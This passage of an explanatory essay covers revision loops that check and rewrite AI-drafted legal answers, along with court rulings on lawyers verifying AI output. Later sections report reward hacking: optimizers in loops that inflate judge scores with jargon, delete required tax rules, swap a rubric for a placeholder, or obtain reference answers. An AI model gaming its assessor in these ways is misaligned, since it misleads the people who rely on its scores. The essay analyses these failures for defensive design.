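| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 25 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 36 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 73 | 70 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 61 | 72 |

The gains are large for the two older general-purpose models and small for the two reasoning models, which probably do some of this analysis anyway. Two of the five sets have only 30 problems each, and none involves law. For the contract question, a restructured prompt might ask for the start date, notice date and end date, then each sum payable with its clause, and finally the answer to the client. A refund without a clause would be easy to notice in that list.

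### Rewriting the standing prompt

The correction in the example is too specific for a standing prompt, because some contracts do provide for refunds. A more general version might be "Where no clause settles a point, say that the contract is silent." Like any change to a standing prompt, this needs testing on many cases, in part to check whether the generator starts saying the contract is silent when a clause does settle the point.

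ProTeGi automates both the rewriting and the testing. It needs a starting prompt and a set of cases with correct labels.

1. Collect failures. The system runs the current prompt on a batch of 64 cases and keeps the ones it got wrong.
2. Describe the fault. A model sees the prompt with four failures at a time and gives four reasons why the prompt could have caused them.
3. Edit the prompt. For each reason, the model rewrites the prompt to remove the fault, and then produces two rewordings of the result. Four failures therefore lead to twelve candidate prompts, and the system takes a random eight from all the candidates that one parent prompt produced.
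4. Test the candidates. The system scores them on random samples of the labelled cases and spends more of its tests on the candidates that look promising.
5. Keep the best four and return to step 1, for six rounds in all.

Step 2 is the weak point, because a model can always produce a reason, even a wrong one. One test task was to detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to make an AI system break its own rules. The prompt had missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques, supposedly for a school project. The model diagnosed the prompt as "too narrowly focused on detecting jailbreak attacks". The edited prompt was for detecting messages related to child grooming, which is a different task. Testing it on other jailbreak messages would reveal the mistake, which someone reading only the diagnosis might miss.

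Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, report that ProTeGi improved on the starting prompts by 15.3 percent on average. Test scores peaked after about three rounds, and further editing brought no gain or began to overfit the training cases. The reported scores are slightly inflated because they take the best test result among the final four prompts. All four tasks had yes-or-no answers, and the main model was a January 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence of how ProTeGi would do on legal memos. Other researchers have since tried it on Swiss law exams, though.

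GEPA follows the same general procedure but changes what the editing model sees and how the system chooses the next prompt to edit. ProTeGi shows the editing model wrong outputs and correct labels. GEPA also shows it the generator's reasoning and any text the assessor produced while scoring, such as compiler errors or failed rubric criteria. It can also use human graders' written reasons for their marks. This format suits a law firm better, because a reviewing lawyer's comment contains much more information than the mark.

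GEPA then tests each edited prompt on the small batch that produced the feedback. If the prompt beats its parent there, GEPA runs it on a separate validation set, which the editing model never sees.

To choose the next prompt to edit, GEPA records which prompt scored highest on each validation case. It keeps the prompts that lead on at least one case and drops any that another prompt beats overall without losing on any case. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more cases. Suppose prompt A averages 70 on a firm's validation questions and prompt B averages 65, but B does best on limitation periods. GEPA can still pick B and build on the wording that makes it good at limitation periods, whereas a search that always edits the prompt with the best average would pass over B.

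On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, the starting prompts scored 48.8 on average. Always editing the best prompt added 6.1 points, keeping the best four as ProTeGi does added 5.1, and GEPA's method added 12.4. Across six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2. When a system contains several prompts, GEPA can also combine the best version of each from different lines of editing. This raised scores slightly with GPT-4.1 mini and lowered them with Qwen3 8B.

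Each task took about 1,800 to 7,100 runs of the system, most of them for validation. In legal work, every run must be scored, and lawyers cannot score thousands. An LLM judge would have to do most of the scoring, and its mistakes would influence which prompt is chosen.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find harmless-looking additions that make answers worse. It added trivia to a plain instruction, including the facts that honey never spoils and that some mammals sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems fell from 76 to 10 percent. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder text from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. Few lawyers reviewing that prompt would have expected the trivia to make the answers worse.

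### Whether a model can correct itself

The simplest method is to have the generator assess its own answer, with no source to check against and no second model. Self-Refine works this way. Wan and colleagues put its average gain at 20 percent across the tasks in the original 2023 paper, with only modest gains in maths. However, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that self-correction without reliable outside feedback often failed to improve answers to reasoning problems, such as school maths. Drawing several independent answers and taking the most common one could do better for the same number of attempts.

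The findings are compatible. Self-Refine's larger gains came on tasks such as writing dialogue, where quality depends largely on a reader's preference, and a model can often recognize that its own reply is dull. Noticing a reasoning error requires the ability whose lack caused the error. When Wan and colleagues re-ran Self-Refine, mean accuracy fell for three of the four models, which fits this explanation. The worst case was DeepSeek-R1 on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24, where Self-Refine corrected 5 percent of the answers and turned 38 percent from right to wrong.

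*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison between self-correction and revision with outside feedback. It has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, and 14 percent of the problems are in law. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items on average, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. Each of 34 models answered and then had up to four chances to revise. In one condition the models received no guidance, and in the other they were told which checklist items they had failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

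| Model | First answer | Turn 5, unaided | Turn 5, told what failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |

Most models gained about 2 points or less when correcting themselves on their own, and many scored lower. When given the items they had failed, nine of the eleven proprietary reasoning models passed 90 percent by the fifth turn. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may correct themselves better.

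Law was a partial exception. Unaided, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on the 142 law problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while GPT-5 did poorly. Most of these problems are California bar exam essays, whose checklists average 13 items. Models may detect a missing issue in an essay more easily than a wrong step in a proof. The gains are still small, at about 11 problems for Claude and seven for Gemini.

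The scores above 90 percent need careful reading because the feedback comes from the same checklist used for scoring. Most of the checklists were built from reference answers, so an item asking whether the essay discusses the attorney's conflict of interest, for example, reveals the issue the model missed. The model then only has to write about that issue well enough to satisfy the judge, GPT-4.1, which agreed with human annotators on 90 percent of a sample. The results therefore show what a loop can do when its assessor already has a list of what a good answer contains. They cannot show whether the revisions introduced errors that the checklist does not cover.

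In another experiment, closer to real practice, Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the checklist items and tracked the other half. The models fixed what the feedback mentioned and made little progress on the rest. If a legal assessor detects only half of the problems in a draft, the second draft will probably be better on those points and about as bad on the others.

Much of the benefit comes from the criteria alone. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the complete checklist, with no indication of which items it had failed, its pass rate rose from 29.5 to 75.8 percent by the fifth turn. A firm that has a rubric for a type of question can put the criteria in the first prompt and may need one fewer round of revision.

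### When the feedback is complete and correct

A loop can also fail because the generator does not act on good feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated this cause with tasks that fixed code can check completely. Some required a text of an exact length that contained certain words. Others required words in particular positions, or a set number of sentences with limits on their length or vocabulary. After each draft, the same code that judged success reported every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete, so the feedback was always correct and complete.

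Each of 19 models had eight revisions. Their average success across the three kinds of task ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The exact-length tasks show most clearly how much the feedback contributed, because almost no model succeeded at them on the first draft. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
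|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 | 25.1 | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8 | 3.1 | 16.9 | 30.0 |

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it revises answers from feedback. Llama 3.1 8B did much better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. Llama also did better than other small models, and better first drafts do not explain its lead. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama and three other models the same drafts to revise, Llama succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often. A firm that uses a cheaper model to generate answers should test separately how well it revises them.

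The strongest 2026 models nearly always succeed on these tasks, so feedback quality is more likely to be what limits them. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because adding seven words requires no legal judgment. Even a correct legal finding can leave the generator with a hard problem, such as rebuilding an argument after losing its main authority. *Feedback Friction* (2025), by a different group of researchers, found that models can keep a wrong answer even after a targeted critique written with access to the correct answer.

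Depending on the kind of task, 79 to 90 percent of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. Among exact-length runs still failing after four revisions, those that had only repeated earlier drafts had odds of later success about 5 percent as high as those that had never repeated one, after adjusting for how close each run was to the target.

One possible cause of repeated drafts is that the model sees its earlier drafts and copies them. To test this, the researchers continued runs that had begun to repeat, once with the full history of drafts and feedback and once with only the current draft and its feedback. Without the history, Llama 3.1 8B produced a new draft 42 percentage points more often and GLM-4 9B 49 points more often. Their final success rates rose much less, by 10.8 points to 21.7 percent and by 5.0 points to 8.3 percent. In other models and tasks, the effect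 of removing the history ranged from reducing repetition by 36 points to increasing it by 61 points.

So there is no general rule that a fresh context is better. Even the shorter continuation kept the current draft, so the experiment does not test starting from nothing. With a fresh start, the generator may repeat an error that an earlier round removed. The appended correction in the contract example avoids this by recording the error and the parts worth keeping, so the generator needs neither the old draft nor the conversation about it. After several rounds, a query prompt should include the findings from all of them.

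Code can detect a repeated draft with very little compute. If the draft has not changed, sending the same finding again is unlikely to help, so the system should try a different kind of change, such as searching for a missing source or splitting the question.

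## Accepting, retrying or handing over to a person

After each assessment, the system can issue the draft, revise the prompt and try again, or pass the question to a person. Trying again is worthwhile only if revision repairs more wrong answers than it breaks right ones. A firm can work this out from five numbers:

- *e*, the share of drafts that are wrong
- *d*, the chance that the assessor rejects a wrong draft (its detection rate)
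- *f*, the chance that it rejects a right draft (its false alarm rate)
- *r*, the chance that revision repairs a rejected draft that was wrong
- *b*, the chance that revision breaks a rejected draft that was right

### When another round helps

Suppose the generator writes 1,000 first drafts and 300 are wrong (*e* = 0.30). The assessor has the same rates as in the calibration example (*d* = 0.80, *f* = 0.20). Revision repairs half of the wrong drafts it receives (*r* = 0.50) and breaks a tenth of the right ones (*b* = 0.10).

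The assessor rejects 240 wrong drafts, and revision repairs 120 of them. It also rejects 140 right drafts, and revision breaks 14. That leaves 300 − 120 + 14 = 194 wrong answers, or 19.4 percent. In general, the share of wrong answers after one round is:

*e′* = *e* − *e·d·r* + (1 − *e*)·*f·b*

The second term counts repairs and the third counts breakages, so the round helps only if *e·d·r* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*f·b*.

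A firm that worries about missed errors may tighten the assessor until it rejects almost everything. Suppose *d* rises to 0.95 and *f* to 0.90. Most findings now concern drafts that had nothing wrong with them, and the generator can damage these drafts by trying to satisfy the findings. So suppose also that *r* falls to 0.30 and *b* rises to 0.40.

| Per 1,000 drafts | First assessor | Over-strict assessor |
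|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts rejected | 240 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Right drafts rejected | 140 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Repairs | 120 | 86 |
| Breakages | 14 | 252 |
| Wrong answers after the round | 194 (19%) | 466 (47%) |

The over-strict assessor detects more errors, but the firm ends up with 50% more wrong answers than it started with. The rates are invented, but GANDR's accuracy also fell when Qian and colleagues gave it a much stricter acceptance rule.

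The condition also depends on how often the generator's drafts are wrong. With the first assessor's rates, each round adds as many errors as it removes when 4.8 percent of drafts are wrong. Below that level it adds more than it removes, because most of the drafts it could change are already right. A loop that helped with an older model can therefore start adding errors after the firm switches to a better one.

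Calibration gives *d* and *f*, but estimating *r* and *b* requires more expert labels. Experts have to judge each rejected draft and its revision without knowing which came first. The breakage rate is harder to measure because a decent assessor rejects few correct drafts. The calibration example had only 14 such drafts, and even if revision broke none of them, the true rate could still be nearly 20 percent.

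### Errors that more rounds cannot reach

The first assessor immediately accepts 620 drafts, of which 60 are wrong, about 10 percent as in the calibration example. These drafts are never revised, and assessing them again won't help if the assessor repeats its verdicts.

The next table shows what happens to the same questions over up to three rounds, assuming that all four rates stay constant and the system assesses the last draft before deciding what to do with it.

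| Rounds allowed | Wrong answers if every last draft goes out | Drafts accepted | Wrong among accepted | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 620 | 60 (9.7%) | 380 |
| 1 | 194 | 844 | 87 (10.3%) | 156 |
| 2 | 145 | 934 | 99 (10.6%) | 66 |
| 3 | 124 | 972 | 104 (10.7%) | 28 |

Extra rounds cut the total number of errors but make the accepted answers slightly less accurate, because 35 percent of the redrafts after the first round are wrong, compared with 30 percent of first drafts. The main benefit of retrying is that people have fewer questions to answer, and that saving of labour can be worth a lot.

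A real loop would probably do worse than this, since later rounds get harder questions and the errors that survive tend to be ones the assessor misses. To catch the 60 wrong answers accepted in the first round, the firm needs a check with different weaknesses, such as a test of whether each authority is still good law, or review by a person. If a second check caught half of them without rejecting any right drafts, the error rate among answers accepted in the first round would fall to about 5 percent, which no number of extra rounds could achieve here.

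### When to stop retrying

The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds, which caps the cost and the waiting time and is easy to explain to a client. In the example, the first round removes 106 errors, the second 49 and the third 21, so two or three rounds is a reasonable place to start. Most questions stop early, so the average cost is below the cap. With three rounds allowed, the system writes an average of 1.6 drafts per question.

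Assessing a draft adds cost even when the draft needs no revision. GANDR accepted the first draft in 98.6 percent of runs and still cost 3.0 to 3.3 times as much as the structured single prompt that Qian and colleagues compared it with.

A second rule stops the loop when the score no longer improves, to avoid paying for rounds that achieve nothing. The firm first needs to know how much the score varies by chance, which it can learn by scoring the same drafts several times. The rule can also stop too early. On Jiang and colleagues' exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed most of the time after one revision but rarely after four, so waiting for two rounds without improvement is safer than waiting for one. The findings may be a better guide than the score, because a generator that has failed twice to fix the same fault is unlikely to fix it on the third attempt.

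A repeated draft is another reason to stop retrying, unless the system has a different kind of change left to try. The repeat check should compare claims and citations as well as the exact text, because otherwise a moved comma would make an old draft look new.

Keeping the best draft so far guards against the last draft being worse than an earlier one. If three drafts score 74, 78 and 71 against a threshold of 80, the reviewer should see the second one first. However, the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, because it tends to belong to a draft that the assessor overrated. The rule is fine for choosing which draft to show a person, but it does not justify approving a draft that scored below the threshold.

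Some findings should send the question to a person immediately. Another draft will not help if the answer depends on a date the client never supplied, or if a second search fails to find the governing authority.

People do not always do better than the machine, though. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested when to hand over to people, using 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models that needed fact-checking. An AI checker got 87.7 percent right, and a majority vote of human raters got 80.6 percent. The researchers ran the AI checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was lowest, people got 71.3 percent right and the AI got 60.5 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

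The raters were online workers with no special skill in fact-checking, so lawyers checking law should add more than they did. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. The method still suits a loop, because disagreement among the generator's drafts gives some information that the assessor's score does not.

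### Failing closed

When the attempts run out, the system should mark the answer as not approved and send it to a person. In the three-round example, 20 of the 28 drafts still not accepted at the end are wrong, compared with about one in ten of the accepted ones. If the system issued those drafts as if they had passed, readers would have no warning that they are much more likely to be wrong.

GANDR works this way. In 13 of Qian and colleagues' 925 runs, the system used up its attempts and returned the answer marked as not passed, with a full record of the assessment. Revision never turned a failing draft into a passing one, so the loop's only benefit was to keep those 13 answers from going out unmarked.

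Failing closed protects only against faults that the acceptance test covers. GANDR accepts a draft when fixed code confirms that it has the required structure, even if the claim-by-claim audit found problems. In the intellectual property example, the answer passed although the audit had marked one claim as unsupported. A missing or unreadable verdict should also count as a failure.

The reviewer needs more than the final draft:

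- The answer, with its status written in the document itself, because people copy files and forward them.
- Each claim next to the passage cited for it, with a link to the full source, since a passage can mislead out of context.
- The assessor's verdict on each claim, with the reason.
- The rejected drafts and what the assessor found wrong with each one.

Rejected drafts are useful because the assessor may have been wrong. The over-strict assessor rejected 915 first drafts, 630 of which were correct. Differences between drafts also show where the question is difficult. If one draft gives a notice period of 60 days and the next gives 90, the reviewer knows which clause to read first.

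GANDR's verdicts also need some caution. Two law-trained annotators checked its verdicts on 148 claims and agreed with each other on 131. Among those 131, 80 percent of the claims GANDR flagged did need attention, but its exact label (partly supported, unsupported or citing the wrong source) was much less reliable. An interface should probably show "check this claim" and the reason, and leave out the exact label.

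### The lawyer's own duty to check

The American Bar Association's ethics committee wrote in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers must check AI output, and that how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large number of contracts may not have to read every one if they have already tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries.

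That is a form of calibration, and the closest the American guidance comes to letting a tested tool replace some human checking. A critic writing in the National Law Review objects that past experience is a weak basis for checking less, because vendors keep updating their models. The committee itself called these tools "a rapidly moving target". The objection is good if the lawyer tested the tool once, a year ago, but much weaker if the firm repeats the test after every update.

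Courts have been stricter about filings. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), two immigration lawyers filed an asylum brief citing two nonexistent cases. Unlicensed law graduates had written the legal argument, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases. When the lawyers noticed the problem, they called it a typographical error and asked to substitute two real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support the brief's claims. A loop that checks only whether cases exist could also replace a fake case with a real one that doesn't support the claim.

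The court held that whoever submits a filing must read the authorities cited in it, however the filing was prepared. Checking that the cases are real and roughly on the right subject is not enough. The judges quoted a 2025 California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, under which lawyers cannot delegate the check to "AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology". That wording is broad enough to cover both deterministic checks and LLM judges.

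According to TBowlesLaw's *A.I. Flameout*, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. For two years, lawyers at the firm must swear in every filing that the signing attorney personally verified it. The judges said that the repeated false explanations made the penalty heavier, and that early disclosure might have led to a lighter one.

Using a reputable tool does not excuse errors in its output. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed defence lawyer drafted two briefs with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, then spent six hours working on the first. The file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", made the court suspicious. The quoted authorities were real, but three quotations appeared in none of them. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in an earlier case, when the court had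 upheld the increase. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent its opinion to the Kentucky bar's disciplinary clerk.

Other judges have reached similar results in 2026. In Mississippi, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers, on both sides of a fee dispute, for "blindly relying on technology" (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*). In Delaware, local counsel who received a brief at the last minute escaped a fine, but the judge still found that he had broken the conduct rules (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

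Some courts now have rules about checking documents drafted with AI. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes one from Arlene Lindsay, a federal magistrate judge. Her rule requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a document to disclose it and certify that they have checked every part the AI drafted, including all citations.

In New South Wales, Australia, the *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (NSW Government Gazette, 2025) requires an author who used generative AI for written submissions to verify that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. The author must not rely "solely" on a generative AI tool to do this. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) added the word "solely" in January 2025 as a clarification, and the state's Local Court adopted the note a year later. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales' *Use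 of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* omits "solely" from the same rule, and so rules out any AI verification.

Under the Supreme Court's wording, a loop may help with the check as long as a person also does the check. The note also excludes dedicated legal search software from its definition of generative AI. A firm could therefore look up citations in a legal database without breaching the ban, though the author would still have to vouch for their accuracy and relevance.

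None of these courts has accepted an automated check as a substitute for a lawyer's own reading. They have not considered a carefully tested one, because the lawyers they punished had barely checked at all. But the Ninth Circuit based its reasoning on the lawyer's signature rather than the tool's reliability, so a lower error rate would probably not change the result.

Firms also have a practical reason to keep the loop's records. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit ordered the lawyer to supply a copy of every authority he cited and explain how he checked the briefs. *Guidelines Gen AI*, which covers judges in New South Wales, also provides for asking lawyers what verification process they followed. With a record of each claim, its source and the person who read it, a firm could answer both requests.

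### Whether a pass makes reviewers check less

In the three-round example, the assessor accepted 104 of the 124 wrong answers. A reviewer who studies the unapproved drafts and skims the approved ones would carefully examine only about one in six of the wrong answers.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting kinds of error, in which people either follow bad advice or fail to act because the machine did not prompt them. When an answer passes the quality check, the second kind becomes more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of older automated systems in aviation and monitoring work overlooked problems the systems had not flagged.

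The clearest measurements come from medicine and concern bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
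|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts missed more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. A trained reader could look at each film in moments, but checking a legal claim can mean reading a whole opinion. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check.

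Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues gave human raters ten forms of AI help with fact-checking. Raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. They did not when they saw only the search results and selected quotations, and the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. As raters became more practised, however, the quotations stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

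*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found a similar difference among people checking AI answers against a source document. Those who also saw an explanation from a language model accepted the answers more often than those who had only the document. Those who saw retrieved passages accepted them less often and tended to reject too many. In legal work, rejecting a correct answer usually does less harm than accepting a wrong one.

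None of these experiments showed lawyers a loop's pass verdict, so the size of the effect in a law firm is unknown, but its direction is consistent enough to guide design. A firm can first show the reviewer the answer and the source passages, ask for a decision on each claim, and then reveal the assessor's verdicts. Earlier research cited by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues suggests that asking people to decide before they see AI advice can reduce over-reliance.

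Reviewers also have good reason not to trust a favourable verdict. GANDR's published rates imply that it marked 35 of the 131 claims as supported and that the annotators questioned 11 of those. The sample is small, but a reviewer who skipped the claims marked as supported would have missed all 11.

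## How loops drift toward their assessor, and what prevents it

A pass verdict on a third draft deserves less trust than the same verdict on a first draft, because the assessor had already rejected two versions and the loop kept rewriting until one passed. Some third drafts pass because the revisions fixed the answer, and others because they contain something the assessor overrates.

Random errors in the assessor do limited damage because they do not push revisions in any one direction. If a judge's scores vary randomly by a few points, the loop will sometimes keep a bad revision and sometimes drop a good one. Consistent errors steer the loop toward whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge gives a few extra points to any answer containing the phrase "on its proper construction". A revision that happens to add the phrase scores higher, so the loop keeps it and builds the next revision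 on it. The loop does not have to be designed to find this weakness, because trying variations and keeping the ones that score best is enough.

### The gap between score and quality

Wahi's comparison of reward hacking in weights, selection and prompts measures the problem as a proxy gap. A proxy is a stand-in for what someone really wants, and here the assessor's score stands in for the quality of the answer. If *S* is the assessor's average score over many questions, and *Q* is the average true quality on the same scale, then:

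proxy gap = *S* − *Q*

Suppose first drafts average 70 from the assessor and 68 from independent experts. After ten revisions of the standing prompt, the assessor's average has risen to 82, but that alone doesn't show whether the answers improved. If the experts' average has risen to 79, the revisions worked. If it is still 68, the gap has grown from 2 points to 14 and the loop has been reward hacking.

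A large gap between a judge's scores and true quality can exist without hacking. A judge that gives every answer 10 points too many still ranks answers in the right order, so a loop that follows its scores moves toward better answers. However, the threshold is then effectively 10 points lower, so the system will issue weaker answers. The warning sign of hacking is a gap that widens as the loop runs, which only people or tests outside the loop can detect.

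### Why a flaw in a standing prompt spreads

Three common methods use a score to change a system's output. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. Selection draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Prompt revision rewrites the instructions. All three can exploit the same flaw in the assessor. If the assessor rewards length, training makes the model wordier, selection picks the longest draft, and prompt revision adds an instruction to elaborate.

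Selection, prompt revision and training differ in how widely an exploit of the assessor spreads once it is found. With selection, the exploit has to turn up again for every question. If the generator writes the overrated kind of answer once in 200 attempts, ten drafts will contain no such answer 95 percent of the time. With prompt revision, the exploit has to turn up only once, because one sentence accepted into the prompt then applies to every later question and can make a rare fault common. Training also makes a fault permanent, and nobody can read it in the weights as they can in a prompt.

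Wahi illustrates the differences with a small calculation. A model can give five answers, each with a fixed probability, a true quality and an assessor's score, all between 0 and 1. One assessor overrates two poor answers that the model rarely gives, and another overrates a worthless answer that it gives half the time. The table shows the average score and quality under each assessor. The rows for 8 and 100 drafts apply Wahi's formula to those figures.

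| Method | Rare answers overrated: score | Quality | Common answer overrated: score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Best of 8 drafts | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Best of 100 drafts | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Prompt revision, with a limit | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

When the assessor overrates rare answers, some selection more than doubles the quality, but too much selection picks out the overrated answers and does worse than a single pass. The limit on prompt revision helps here because it stops the prompt from making the model give the most overrated answer every time. When the assessor overrates a common answer, the limit hardly helps, because a small change to the prompt is enough to make the model give that answer nearly every time.

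The "prompt" in this calculation is a formula, so the numbers don't measure how often real prompts go wrong. They do suggest that the assessor's most dangerous mistakes are about wrong answers the generator already writes often, so a firm should calibrate the assessor on its own generator's drafts.

When a firm combines these methods, a revised standing prompt can make a fault more common, and retrying each question then gives that fault several chances to get past the assessor. The firm may miss this if it tests the prompt and the retry loop separately.

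### When one model writes and grades

An early experiment showed that a loop can hack its assessor without any training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started from 23 human-written college application essays. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both judge and author. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and wrote comments. The author rewrote the essay using this feedback, and the pair repeated the process five times. Three people with humanities backgrounds scored each version on the same criteria.

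GPT-3.5's scores were close to the human annotators' on the original essays. After that, its scores climbed well above theirs, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on grammar and punctuation.

The experiment also included a second GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time, without the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, so GPT-3.5 could still grade the essays reasonably well, and the problem came from grading them inside the conversation that had produced them.

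To test this, the researchers varied how many earlier rounds the judge and the author could see. The judge's scores drifted from the human scores when both roles saw one earlier round, and drifted further when both saw three. When one role saw one round and the other saw three, the difference from the human scores was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the same history therefore mattered more than its length. With only 23 essays, though, the test could have missed a real difference.

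GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and both are now far behind the best models. The evidence from newer models comes from different settings. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write answers to school maths problems that the same model, acting as judge, would accept.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
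| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |

Rewarding answers that matched the correct one instead barely changed the judge's pass rate and raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. This shows that optimising against the judge caused the inflation. The effect was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter judge that wrongly accepted 13 percent of its own bad answers before training, compared with 65 percent for Qwen. A stricter judge leaves fewer errors to exploit, but it may also reject more correct answers.

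The study changed the weights of small models, so its numbers do not carry over to a loop that revises prompts for a frontier model. But its judge, like the judge in most live legal loops, had no reference answer.

### Three failures in production

Wahi ran prompt-revising loops for several months in 2026, mostly on contract and compliance review. A model called the optimizer rewrote the prompts, and the loop kept the versions that scored best.

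In one compliance task, a judge checked whether the system's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's, giving a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer wrote a prompt that put a fixed introduction full of those terms in front of every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system was no better at finding problems in contracts, so a firm that looked only at the pass rate would have mistaken the change for a great success.

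Another failure began with a wrong label. The software that turned reviewers' comments into test labels searched for particular text. If the text was missing, it recorded the clause as compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The system correctly flagged the omission, but the test counted this as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse.

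In one loop that was tuning a judge of software code, the optimizer replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote loose text that the scoring program could not read, so the program silently gave every item a 3 out of 5. The human scores tended to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop therefore chose the placeholder prompt, and a person noticed the problem later.

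In some early runs, agents also obtained the reference answers, which produced a 100 percent pass rate on a contract task where their real rate was 68.1 percent.

Anyone who read the new prompts could have spotted all three bad revisions: the introduction full of jargon, the missing tax rules and the placeholder. A loop may generate hundreds of prompts, and nobody will read them all, but someone can read the winning one next to the prompt it replaces.

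### Meaning that shifts with each rewrite

A loop can also drift without any obvious failure, because each rewrite may change the meaning a little. Legal advice depends on words such as "may", "usually" and "unless". If a rewrite turns "the tenant may have a right to terminate" into "the tenant has a right to terminate", the advice has changed even though it reads better.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or simplify sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then measured whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain. In the worst cases, about three quarters of the outputs differed in certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as to make it sound less certain. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased radiology findings, 20 percent sounded more certain after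 one rewrite and 40 percent after five. Instructions to the model reduced the problem but did not remove it.

Certainty is hard to measure. The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini, and the people they compared it with agreed only weakly with one another. The model was still closer to the group's average view than the typical person was.

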